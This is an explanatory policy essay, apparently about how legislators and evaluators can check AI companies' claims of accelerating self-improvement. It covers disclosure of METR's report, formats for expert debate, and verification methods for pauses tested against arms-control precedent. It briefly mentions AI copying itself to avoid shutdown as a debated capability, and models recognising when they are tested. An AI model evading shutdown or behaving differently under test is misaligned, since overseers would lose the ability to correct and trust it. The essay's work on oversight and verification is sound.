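Byrne's second request answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, since rivals wouldn't see the report. MPs or their staff could still leak it. Byrne's letter did not explain who would read the report or how the committee would protect it, and Anthropic could fairly ask about both. Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The refusal alone doesn't show that, because a company that sincerely feared a race might also hide methods that would speed up its rivals, and outsiders can't tell that motive from a commercial one.

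The full report would give the committee only METR's account of the evidence. From that, the committee could judge whether METR had strong reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, and whether the redacted passages contained anything the public needed to know. To check Anthropic's compute data or test scores, the committee would need the underlying records and experts to analyse them.

#### A US subpoena

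Byrne made both requests by letter, and a Commons committee has little practical means of forcing an American company to comply. A committee of the US Congress could issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, for both the report and its underlying data. Commercial sensitivity does not by itself excuse a company from obeying a subpoena, although committees often agree to keep such material confidential.

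To issue a subpoena, the committee would need enough political support and would have to know what to ask for. A legal fight could last for months, and by then the evidence would describe old models. The strongest objection is that companies might share less with evaluators if they expected Congress to obtain everything the evaluators saw. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators agree in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosure. A law that required companies to keep certain records and show them to a government institute would reduce this problem, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to work with METR.

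### Sharing evidence that has to stay secret

Confidential disclosure, as Byrne proposed, is the simplest alternative to publication and complete secrecy. It suits a body that has to make a decision, such as a committee considering a new law. But the public would have to trust the committee as well as METR, and the committee couldn't explain its conclusion in full. If its members disagreed about what the evidence showed, outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

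A secure reading room gives the company more protection, because visitors read the documents on the company's premises or at a government office and may not copy them. This would work for the redacted passages in METR's assessment, which an expert could read in about a day. It works less well for raw data, unless the room also has computers on which visitors can run their own calculations. Visitors also cannot tell whether the company has shown them everything relevant.

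A second evaluator would be the best check on METR's interpretation. Because much of the redacted evidence is open to interpretation, another competent team might credit AI with 40% of the speed-up where METR credited it with 80%. Both teams could publish their percentages without revealing trade secrets, and the size of the gap would show how much the result depends on judgment. The second team should form its own view before it sees METR's. It should also have no close ties to METR, which is harder than it sounds because Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates help outsiders interpret METR's result, both work for METR, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If both teams used the same data from Anthropic, however,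 any errors in it would affect both results.

Industry-wide aggregates would let the public see a trend without exposing any company's figures. Each company would report to a government institute or another trusted body, which would publish only the total or the average. If only two companies took part, though, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. An average can also hide the most important fact, that one company is speeding up sharply. If one company were progressing three times as fast as before and three others at their old rates, the average speed-up would be 1.5. Aggregates are therefore better for tracking the industry than for checking one company's claim, and they are only as accurate as the figures companies submit.

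All of these methods can fail if the company leaves something out. Whistleblowers may be outsiders' only source of evidence that an evaluator doesn't know exists. As part of its transparency proposals, IFP wants Congress to protect them by law. For claims about self-improvement, the protection would need to cover reports that a company had overstated or understated its rate of progress, even if nobody was in immediate danger. Letting employees speak to an outside evaluator without going through their managers would also help. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about its risk report, and Anthropic said that it had received no reports of breaches of its scaling policy related to sabotage. Such an answer is only weak reassurance, because employees may be afraid to come forward or may each know too little to recognise a problem.

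## Running the debate between experts and policymakers

Even if the UK committee obtains METR's full report, its members will have to ask experts what it means, and the experts will disagree. The members can use a well-run debate to find out which question the experts disagree on and what evidence would change anyone's mind.

### Where the disagreement lies

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. It listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues found in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level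 discovery by then, as did 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

A debate should therefore spend little time on demonstrations of current models and more on why people expect progress to continue, speed up or stall. For self-improvement, that means asking whether AI will acquire research taste, whether a shortage of compute will slow research and how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find.

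The groups did differ on how much time AI saves them now. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. People who see this every day may find rapid progress easier to believe, but they may also be generalising from an unusual workplace.

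The surveys can't show which group is right. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), notes that staff from every department took part, so the 91% includes people who don't do AI research. The adults came from an online panel that people choose to join. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question. The staff didn't have that option, and the analysis left those answers out. When the pollster repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, less than half the figure for staff.

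Organisers can choose between several formats for exploring such a disagreement.

| Format | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Two groups of opponents and weeks of their time | Questions that would move each side, with forecasts | The sides understand each other and still don't move |
| Forecasting panel | Precise questions and many forecasters | Probabilities that anyone can score later | The question that is easy to score isn't the one in dispute |
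| Structured interviews | The same questions, put to experts in private | Candid reasons and possible milestones | Volunteers are unrepresentative, and nobody tests what they say |
| Legislative hearing | Witnesses, documents and the power to require an oath | A public record, with penalties for lying | Short questions get rehearsed answers |
| Company convening | The company's own information and invited guests | Whatever the company publishes | The host picks the guests, the questions and the summary |

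### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt from April and May 2023. The two sides disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

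The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field. The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

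The two groups' views hardly converged. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute calculated that the answer should close about 1.2 points, or about 5%, of that gap. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations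 of AI seeking power.

The groups disagreed more about the consequences of AI progress than about the progress itself, so progress in many capabilities was not a strong crux. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, one group's median answer was 2045 and the other's was 2450.

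A dispute about self-improvement may be easier to narrow than one about the distant future, because a forecast for 2028 depends much more directly on events in 2027 than a forecast for 2100 does on events by 2030. This applies only to how fast AI will improve. Two people could agree that research has sped up fivefold and still disagree about whether that is dangerous, so policymakers should debate speed and danger separately.

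Poor wording can keep a crux from settling a disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post commented that the criteria for one crux seemed to vary enormously in difficulty. Starting a new copy of an AI when someone shuts one down is much easier than breaking into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. If an AI passed only the easier test, each side could claim that the result supported its view.

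The debate probably shouldn't be judged by whether anyone converts an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which would be a useful result for a committee too.

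### Forecasting panels

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

These dates are for a much broader milestone than the automated AI research that some company leaders expect by 2028. AI could take over AI research, where a program can check much of the work, decades before it outperforms a very good lawyer or therapist. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' answer to Clark is comparing forecasts of different events. A median can also hide disagreement. If 49 people say 2028 and 51 say 2080, the median is 2080.

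The institute's pilot study with METR dealt with a closer subject, the effects of faster AI research. A panel can ask conditional questions about this, such as how likely a particular harm would be if AI progress became three times as fast. People who doubt the speed-up will happen can still answer, so the panel can separate doubts about the speed-up from doubts about its effects.

Anyone can check a panel's record, which is its great advantage. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had come true by 2025. A forecast of 9.7% for something that happens scores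 0.82 (0.903²), much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The comparison is unfair to the superforecasters because it covers only events that happened, not those they rightly thought unlikely. But it is still a reason to suspect that such panels underestimate near-term AI progress.

### Interviews with researchers

Interviews are better than panels at revealing why people hold their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. All were anonymous and could review their quotes before publication.

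Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy and the main difficulty would be telling good ones from bad.

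The figure of 20 out of 25 describes the people interviewed, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations from earlier participants. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts by position for some of the results. The interviews took place just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic.

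Committee staff should read the paper as well as its popular summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. In the summary, Field (2026) writes that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible", but the paper reports that two of them clearly dismissed the premise and that 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth.

The most useful part for a debate is a list of milestones that participants said would change their minds. One wanted to see AI invent a new way of refining models after their main training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Another suggested an AI that trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost without help. AI has since reached some of the milestones, including top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the debate continues. A milestone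 is more useful if people also write down beforehand how much it would change their views.

### Hearings and company meetings

Field proposes that Congress question the chief executives and senior researchers of the leading AI companies under oath. An oath is most useful for claims about the present, because a forecast for 2028 can turn out badly wrong without being a lie. If an executive testifies that AI did 26% of the company's research last month, and internal records show 60%, the executive may have committed a crime.

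A committee would therefore learn more by asking for measurements than for opinions about the future. It could ask for the company's central estimate of its acceleration last quarter, and how likely the company thought the true figure was to exceed two. Anthropic's private and public risk reports gave different impressions on this point in August. If the committee sent its questions in advance, witnesses would have no excuse for not having the figures, and it could hear trade secrets in a closed session.

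Researchers may speak more frankly in private. Field also suggests that CAISI run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with company researchers, so that officials hear what scientists expect as well as what their employers announce. The results could help a committee decide what to ask in public. These interviews may become more necessary, because half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use.

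Companies can also convene the debate. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic promised to organise conversations "in the coming months" with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, especially about full recursive self-improvement. It said it would publish the results. A month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on society, would release more detail on how AI was speeding up the company's work. The institute's agenda also included how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion.

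The October studies of expectations and employment partly deliver on the May agenda, since they contain internal data that outsiders could not have collected. Both are Anthropic's own research, though the university economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek co-wrote the expectations study. Neither study records the conversations Anthropic promised in June, so they don't show whether it has kept that promise. To be useful to outsiders, such a record would need to include who attended, who chose the questions and where the participants still disagreed, preferably in words the dissenters had approved.

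### Who should take part

An organiser's choice of participants can influence the outcome of a debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and from the effective altruism community, whose members have long worked on AI risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, but nobody can tell whether that came from their expertise or from how the institute recruited them.

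A debate between believers from AI companies and sceptics from universities would have the same flaw. Organisers should look for people whose views are unusual for where they work. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and a researcher at a frontier company who expected change to be gradual and visible.

Having equal numbers on each side is sensible when the purpose is to find cruxes, but an audience can mistake this for the balance of expert opinion. A hearing with one witness who thinks recursive self-improvement is possible and one who thinks it is impossible would give the second view far more prominence than it had in Field's interviews. Equal sides would be much fairer in a debate about explosive growth. For some claims, such as the claim that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, an audit would be more useful than a debate.

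People with private information deserve deference on some questions but not on others. An Anthropic researcher knows far more than any outsider about how the company uses Claude today, but that knowledge is less helpful for predicting what will happen in 2028. Field's interviewees gave three explanations for why researchers at companies and universities disagree: believers choose to join AI companies, company researchers see progress first-hand, and companies have reason to exaggerate. Only the second is a reason to defer to insiders. Former employees' views offer a rough test, because they saw progress from the inside and no longer work for the company. The four in Field's sample had mixed views about the path to automated research, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion.

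When a witness cites evidence the public can't see, the chair can ask what the public should observe by a certain date if the witness is right. An evaluator with access to the evidence can also confirm that it exists and say how strong it is.

Participants may also defer to their own side. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Organisers should therefore collect forecasts privately, before and after the discussion, so that participants can report a change of view without publicly disagreeing with colleagues.

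### Three predictions for a believer and a sceptic

Suppose a believer thinks there is a 60% chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028, as Clark does, and a sceptic puts it at 10%. They agree on three predictions that somebody can check during 2027:

1. **Research taste.** By June 30, AI agents write papers on ten research questions whose human answers are still unpublished. Expert reviewers, who see them mixed in with human papers and don't know which are which, recommend accepting at least three. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts rejected both papers.
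2. **Autonomy.** In August, Claude does at least 10% of Anthropic's measured research and development fully autonomously, and people confirm this by rating a random sample of tasks. The figure for August 2026 was zero.
3. **Acceleration.** Anthropic's capabilities index rises by at least 40 points between January 1 and December 31. The recent rate is about 29 points a year.

Both people then write down how likely each prediction is to come true and what they would think about full automation afterwards. The numbers here are invented.

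| Prediction | Chance that it comes true | Forecast of full automation if it does | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Believer 70%, sceptic 20% | Believer 72%, sceptic 34% | Believer 32%, sceptic 4% |
| Autonomy | Believer 60%, sceptic 20% | Believer 70%, sceptic 22% | Believer 45%, sceptic 7% |
| Acceleration | Believer 50%, sceptic 20% | Believer 68%, sceptic 14% | Believer 52%, sceptic 9% |

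Each person's forecasts must be consistent. The believer's two forecasts after the first test, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to today's 60% (0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 32 = 60). Anyone who would become more confident after a success but no less confident after a failure fails this check, and the organiser should ask them to reconsider.

The research-taste test is the best of the three cruxes. Success should move the sceptic most, from 10% to 34%, because the sceptic's main reason for doubt was that AI lacks research taste. Failure should move the believer most, from 60% to 32%. They start 50 points apart and end up 38 points apart if the test succeeds, or 28 if it fails.

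The autonomy test is more informative if Claude fails it. The believer would then drop to 45%, whereas a pass would raise the sceptic only to 22%, because the autonomous work might be routine. Claude might also fail because Anthropic keeps people involved as a matter of policy, so the two should agree beforehand that such a failure counts for neither side.

The acceleration test is a poor crux for this dispute. If the index rises by 40 points, the believer's estimate goes up by eight points and the sceptic's by four, which leaves them further apart. Both know that a company can speed up without automating everything. The same test would be a much better crux for the argument between METR and nostalgebraist, because their accounts predict different trends in the index.

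The two sides should leave out predictions they already agree on. If both expect Claude to write 95% of Anthropic's code by the end of 2027, they would learn very little if it came true. A neutral person should hold the signed list and judge the results by rules both sides accepted before they knew the outcome.

Real opponents may move much less than this invented pair, because one of the best cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. If the believer and the sceptic write down that they would change their forecasts by only a point or two, policymakers will at least know in advance that the 2027 evidence is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

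## Testing a verification method before relying on it

Governments and rival companies may have to judge claims that a developer has slowed or stopped its automated research, as well as claims of acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and it could verify this. Such a deal would depend on verification methods that are mostly still in development, so people need to know how often those methods fail before they rely on them.

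Anthropic adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It also has to define the forbidden work narrowly enough for someone to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, describes three claims a developer could make: that certain chips are only running models and not training them, that the model it uses for internal research has passed agreed tests, or that its training follows agreed code and data.

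A company could keep a promise not to train models and still continue much of its automated research, because using an AI agent to design experiments or write research code only requires running a model, not training one. Some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle. IFP's example is a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if its purpose is to make models behave as intended.

### Detecting and verifying

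Anthropic calls detectability a lower standard than verifiability. A method detects violations if it reveals some of them, but it verifies compliance only if finding nothing is good evidence that no violations occurred. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a company is secretly breaking a pause. If a method that catches half of all violations finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 11% (0.1 / 0.9). If the method catches 95% of violations, the chance falls to about 1%.

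Anthropic expects even detection to be much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a developer that continued training in secret could take the lead.

### The main methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no large undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres.

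Inspectors use compute accounting to look for undeclared work at known data centres. They estimate how much calculation a site could have done and subtract the work they have confirmed. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If confirmed jobs used 6.5 million of them, the owner has to account for the other 700,000.

The result depends on how precisely inspectors can measure chip-hours. An error of 10% is 720,000 chip-hours, as much as 1,000 chips can supply in that month. Accounting with this margin of error could expose a large secret training run but would miss small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end H100 AI chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

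Inspectors can get information about the type of work chips are doing by attaching power meters to servers, or network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model, and draws it in large synchronised peaks. Power readings reveal few trade secrets, so rivals might accept them more readily than closer inspection. It is still unclear how well these readings would work if an operator tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

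Cryptographic proof can show which model ran. Some recent chips can sign a statement that a particular model is loaded and that nobody has altered the code. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, points out that users have to trust the chip's maker and that current versions are not practical for the largest models. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an output came from a particular model, without revealing the model. Generating the proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have been closing the gap.

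Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work on trusted machines and compare the results. IFP likens this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without checking every receipt. The same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input, which complicates the comparison. At the May workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance. Inspectors can still count machines, read records and interview staff. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects, and that automated review of code and model use would be best for monitoring known companies.

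| Method | What it could show about a slowdown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Whether large undeclared jobs ran at a known site | Small experiments fall within the measurement error |
| Power and network monitoring | What kind of work the chips did | Its reliability against a determined operator is unproven |
| Cryptographic proof, or rerunning a sample | Which model or code ran | It doesn't show what people used the model for |
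| Automated review of code and model use | Whether staff or AI agents did forbidden research | The reviewing AI can make mistakes, and outsiders have to confirm that it sees everything |
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and projects | They depend on what people know and are willing to reveal |

Inspectors cannot use the technical methods on chips they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found that if an agreement covered ever smaller amounts of computing, monitoring known facilities would remain feasible but finding hidden capacity would become intractable. Automating AI research makes this problem worse, because a secret project currently needs both chips and skilled researchers, who could reveal it. Scher points out that once AI can do the research, a project needs only the chips.

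Progress metrics can provide a cross-check. If a developer says it has stopped but its new models keep improving, evaluators should ask why. But nobody can reliably predict how much ability a given amount of computing and research will produce, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

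### Testing a measure of progress

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. One way to choose between such assumptions is to apply them to cases where the correct answer is already known and see which ones produce it.

Evaluators can test a method on past periods for which the answer is already known. For example, OpenAI sped up in 2024, too early for AI coding agents to be the cause. A sound measure of acceleration should detect that speed-up, and a sound method of attributing causes should attribute almost none of it to AI labour. Evaluators can also test for a change on dates when nothing in particular happened, and count how often their method detects one. However, few past periods have known answers, and the people who designed the method already knew about those periods.

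A planted speed-up avoids that weakness. An independent team makes several copies of a realistic set of scores, adds a known acceleration to some of them and gives all the copies to the evaluators. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, six models come out at equal intervals over one year, and each score typically strays from the trend by 3 points. The slope of a line through those six scores has a standard error of

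3 / √0.7 ≈ 3.6 points a year

where 0.7 is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. If the evaluators know the old rate and use the conventional 5% significance level, they will notice a doubling about 99% of the time. They will miss a speed-up of 1.3 times about three times in four. With this method, then, a finding of "no acceleration" would be good evidence against a doubling and poor evidence against anything much smaller.

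Artificial scores cannot show whether the benchmarks themselves are misleading. To test that, a company could train a small model on material close to some of the benchmarks. The evaluators would then check whether their index rose sharply without a similar gain on unfamiliar tasks.

A second team of evaluators could also work blind, using the same data without the company's name or the real dates, so that expectations about the company don't influence its answer. Blinding is harder when the question is what caused the speed-up, because interviews and internal documents soon reveal the company.

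### Calibrating a staff survey

Developers in METR's 2025 trial felt 20% faster with AI but took 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 × 1.19). If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error when they estimated a fourfold uplift in March 2026, the actual uplift was about 2.8-fold. This correction is only an illustration, because the trial involved different people using much weaker tools, and Anthropic would have to measure the error among its own staff.

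To test a survey of AI uplift, its organizers could choose respondents at random and ask each to estimate their uplift on a set of tasks. They would then randomly assign which tasks each respondent does with AI, and time all the tasks. The ratio of estimated to measured uplift gives a correction for everybody else's answers. If people's errors typically differ by a factor of two, a sample of 25 would determine the average correction to within a factor of about 1.3, so a corrected uplift of 2 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.6.

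If staff won't work without AI, the trial could compare two models, as METR's pilot did, as long as the survey asks about the same two. A correction applies only to the kinds of work in the trial, because someone who judges an eight-hour coding task accurately may be badly wrong about a six-month project. The company would have to repeat the trial as its models improve, since people's errors could grow or shrink.

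### Planting violations

For inspections and monitoring, the best test is a series of trials in which some contain a violation and others don't. On chips that are supposed to be only running models, for example, a test team could train a small model for a few hours in some weeks and leave the chips alone in others. A fair trial would go as follows:

1. The developer and the inspectors agree on the rule and on the smallest violation that matters.
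2. An independent team decides at random which trials will contain a violation, and seals a record of its choices.
3. The inspectors report after each trial whether they think there was a violation. They don't know how many to expect.
4. Somebody opens the record, counts the misses and false alarms, and publishes both.

A method that has caught 30 planted violations out of 30 could still miss nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a method misses a fraction *m* of violations, the chance that it catches all of *n* planted ones is (1 − m)^n. With 30 trials, this chance is still 5% when *m* is 9.5%. At the same confidence level, ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 trials without a miss, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

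The same arithmetic applies to random spot checks. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which a data centre commits to a record of its work before inspectors choose a random sample to examine. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors would again need to check 299 to be 95% sure of picking at least one false entry. They would also need a way to recognise that it was false.

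When violations are rare, a method's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites and 5% are breaking the rules. A method that detects 90% of violations catches 45 of the 50 violators. If it also raises a false alarm at 10% of the 950 compliant sites, it flags 95 of those. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about a third, are real.

| Share of sites in violation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 sites | Share of alarms that are real |
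|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 140 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 260 | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | about 55 | 83% |
| 5%, and two independent methods must agree | 81% | 1% | 50 | 81% |

The last row shows the effect of requiring two independent methods to both raise an alarm. Most alarms are then real, but the inspectors catch only 81% of violations (0.9 × 0.9). Combining methods helps less when they rely on the same sensor or the same company's records, because they are not independent. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, and joint trials could show how independent they are.

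Organisers need enough trials without a violation to measure the false-alarm rate accurately. If inspectors raise three false alarms in 30 such trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 27%. If 5% of sites are in violation and inspectors detect 90% of violations, the share of alarms that are real could be from 15% to 69%. An official deciding whether to accuse a company would need a much narrower range.

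Error rates from a trial apply only to violations like the ones in it. A real violator would choose the kind that inspectors are least likely to find, so the team playing the violator needs the freedom to choose its own violations and a reward for evading detection. The trials should also include violations of several sizes, because a detection rate of 90% means little unless readers know whether the violation used half of a data centre or a few chips.

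Repeated inspections can make up for a low detection rate. If a monthly check has a 30% chance of catching a continuing violation, six checks have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6), provided the checks are independent. Repetition won't help with violations that the method can never detect. Six months may also be too long to wait, because a company whose progress had doubled in speed would make a year's ordinary progress in that time.

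### How arms control tested its methods

Governments spent decades testing ways to verify limits on nuclear explosions. IFP cites Project Vela, a programme at the US defence research agency ARPA to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site in 1988. This let both sides compare their instruments on the same explosions before relying on them.

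Seismologists held three international trials of data exchange, the first in 1984, the second in 1991 and the third starting in 1995. In the 1991 trial, four data centres had to reconcile their lists of seismic events, and the organisers used a single centre for the 1995 trial. The organisation preparing to implement the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty held large mock inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It used the first to revise its equipment and procedures before the second.

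Mock inspections of nuclear disarmament faced a problem closer to the one in AI, because the host had secrets to protect. The UK and Norway began working together in 2007, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had collaborated on verifying warhead dismantlement. The two countries started with a single warhead because they considered that the easiest case.

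The exercise used a stand-in device instead of a real warhead. According to a UK government account, the device was based on a source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal. In December 2008, the host and inspection teams visited the facilities and negotiated what the inspectors could see. The inspectors returned in June 2009 for a mock monitoring visit in Norway, which the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

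The exercises exposed a conflict between convincing inspectors and hiding the warhead's design. The two countries used managed access, which limits what inspectors may see and do, and worked on an information barrier, a device that measures an object but displays only whether it passes. Inspectors then have to trust the device. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) lists confidence in verification processes as a separate research area, alongside managed access and information barriers.

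The US and the UK ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two teams negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it, then inspectors monitored the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed that participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted". An AI inspection could fail in the same way if inspectors stopped trusting equipment that worked.

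Later exercises added technology in stages. Germany and France organised one in 2019 that focused on procedures and how participants dealt with one another. A second, at a German research centre in April 2022, included more advanced verification technology, according to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV).

These exercises were good at finding flaws in a procedure but could not measure how often it fails. A successful inspection of one warhead is a single trial, which by the formula above is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

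The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. Inspectors can count, seal and measure warheads, whereas the evidence of AI research is mostly in code and data. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Seismologists can also test their false-alarm rate on thousands of earthquakes a year, while AI inspectors have no natural supply of harmless events that resemble violations.

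Time may be the largest difference from earlier verification regimes, which Anthropic points out took decades to build. The physics of an explosion didn't change during those decades, but AI developers change their chips and training methods every year or two, so a verification method that passed its trials in 2026 might need to be tested again in 2027.

Even so, the information barrier carries over well to AI. IFP describes an "AI inspector", a trusted AI system that would examine a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Like the warhead device, it would need the confidence of both sides, and testing it on planted violations would be one way to earn that confidence.

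### Proposals for testing in the US

IFP estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It proposed an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set targets and deadlines, fund technical teams and coordinate testing.

The consortium would first arrange hardware testbeds, which are clusters of AI chips where engineers could test verification equipment and deliberately break it. Few research groups can afford their own. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions. IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate the hardware.

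Small prizes would go to teams that solved well-defined problems, such as identifying a type of work from power readings or producing cryptographic proofs faster. ZPrize, an existing competition for zero-knowledge proofs, paid out more than $4 million. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best category improved 150-fold.

IFP also proposes a "grand challenge" that resembles a large planted-violation trial. Each team would get a small cluster, a budget and real AI work to run, and would sign mock agreements with the other teams, such as a ban on training. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The prizes would give violators a strong reason to avoid detection, which people who plant violations in ordinary trials often lack.

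To produce usable error rates, the challenge would need every team to tell the organisers in confidence about each violation, because otherwise nobody could count the misses. The number of trials could also be small. If six teams each took part in five mock agreements and broke half of them, there would be 15 violations, and even if all 15 were caught, the true miss rate could still be 18%. IFP adds that no competition could match the effort a powerful state might put into cheating on a real agreement.

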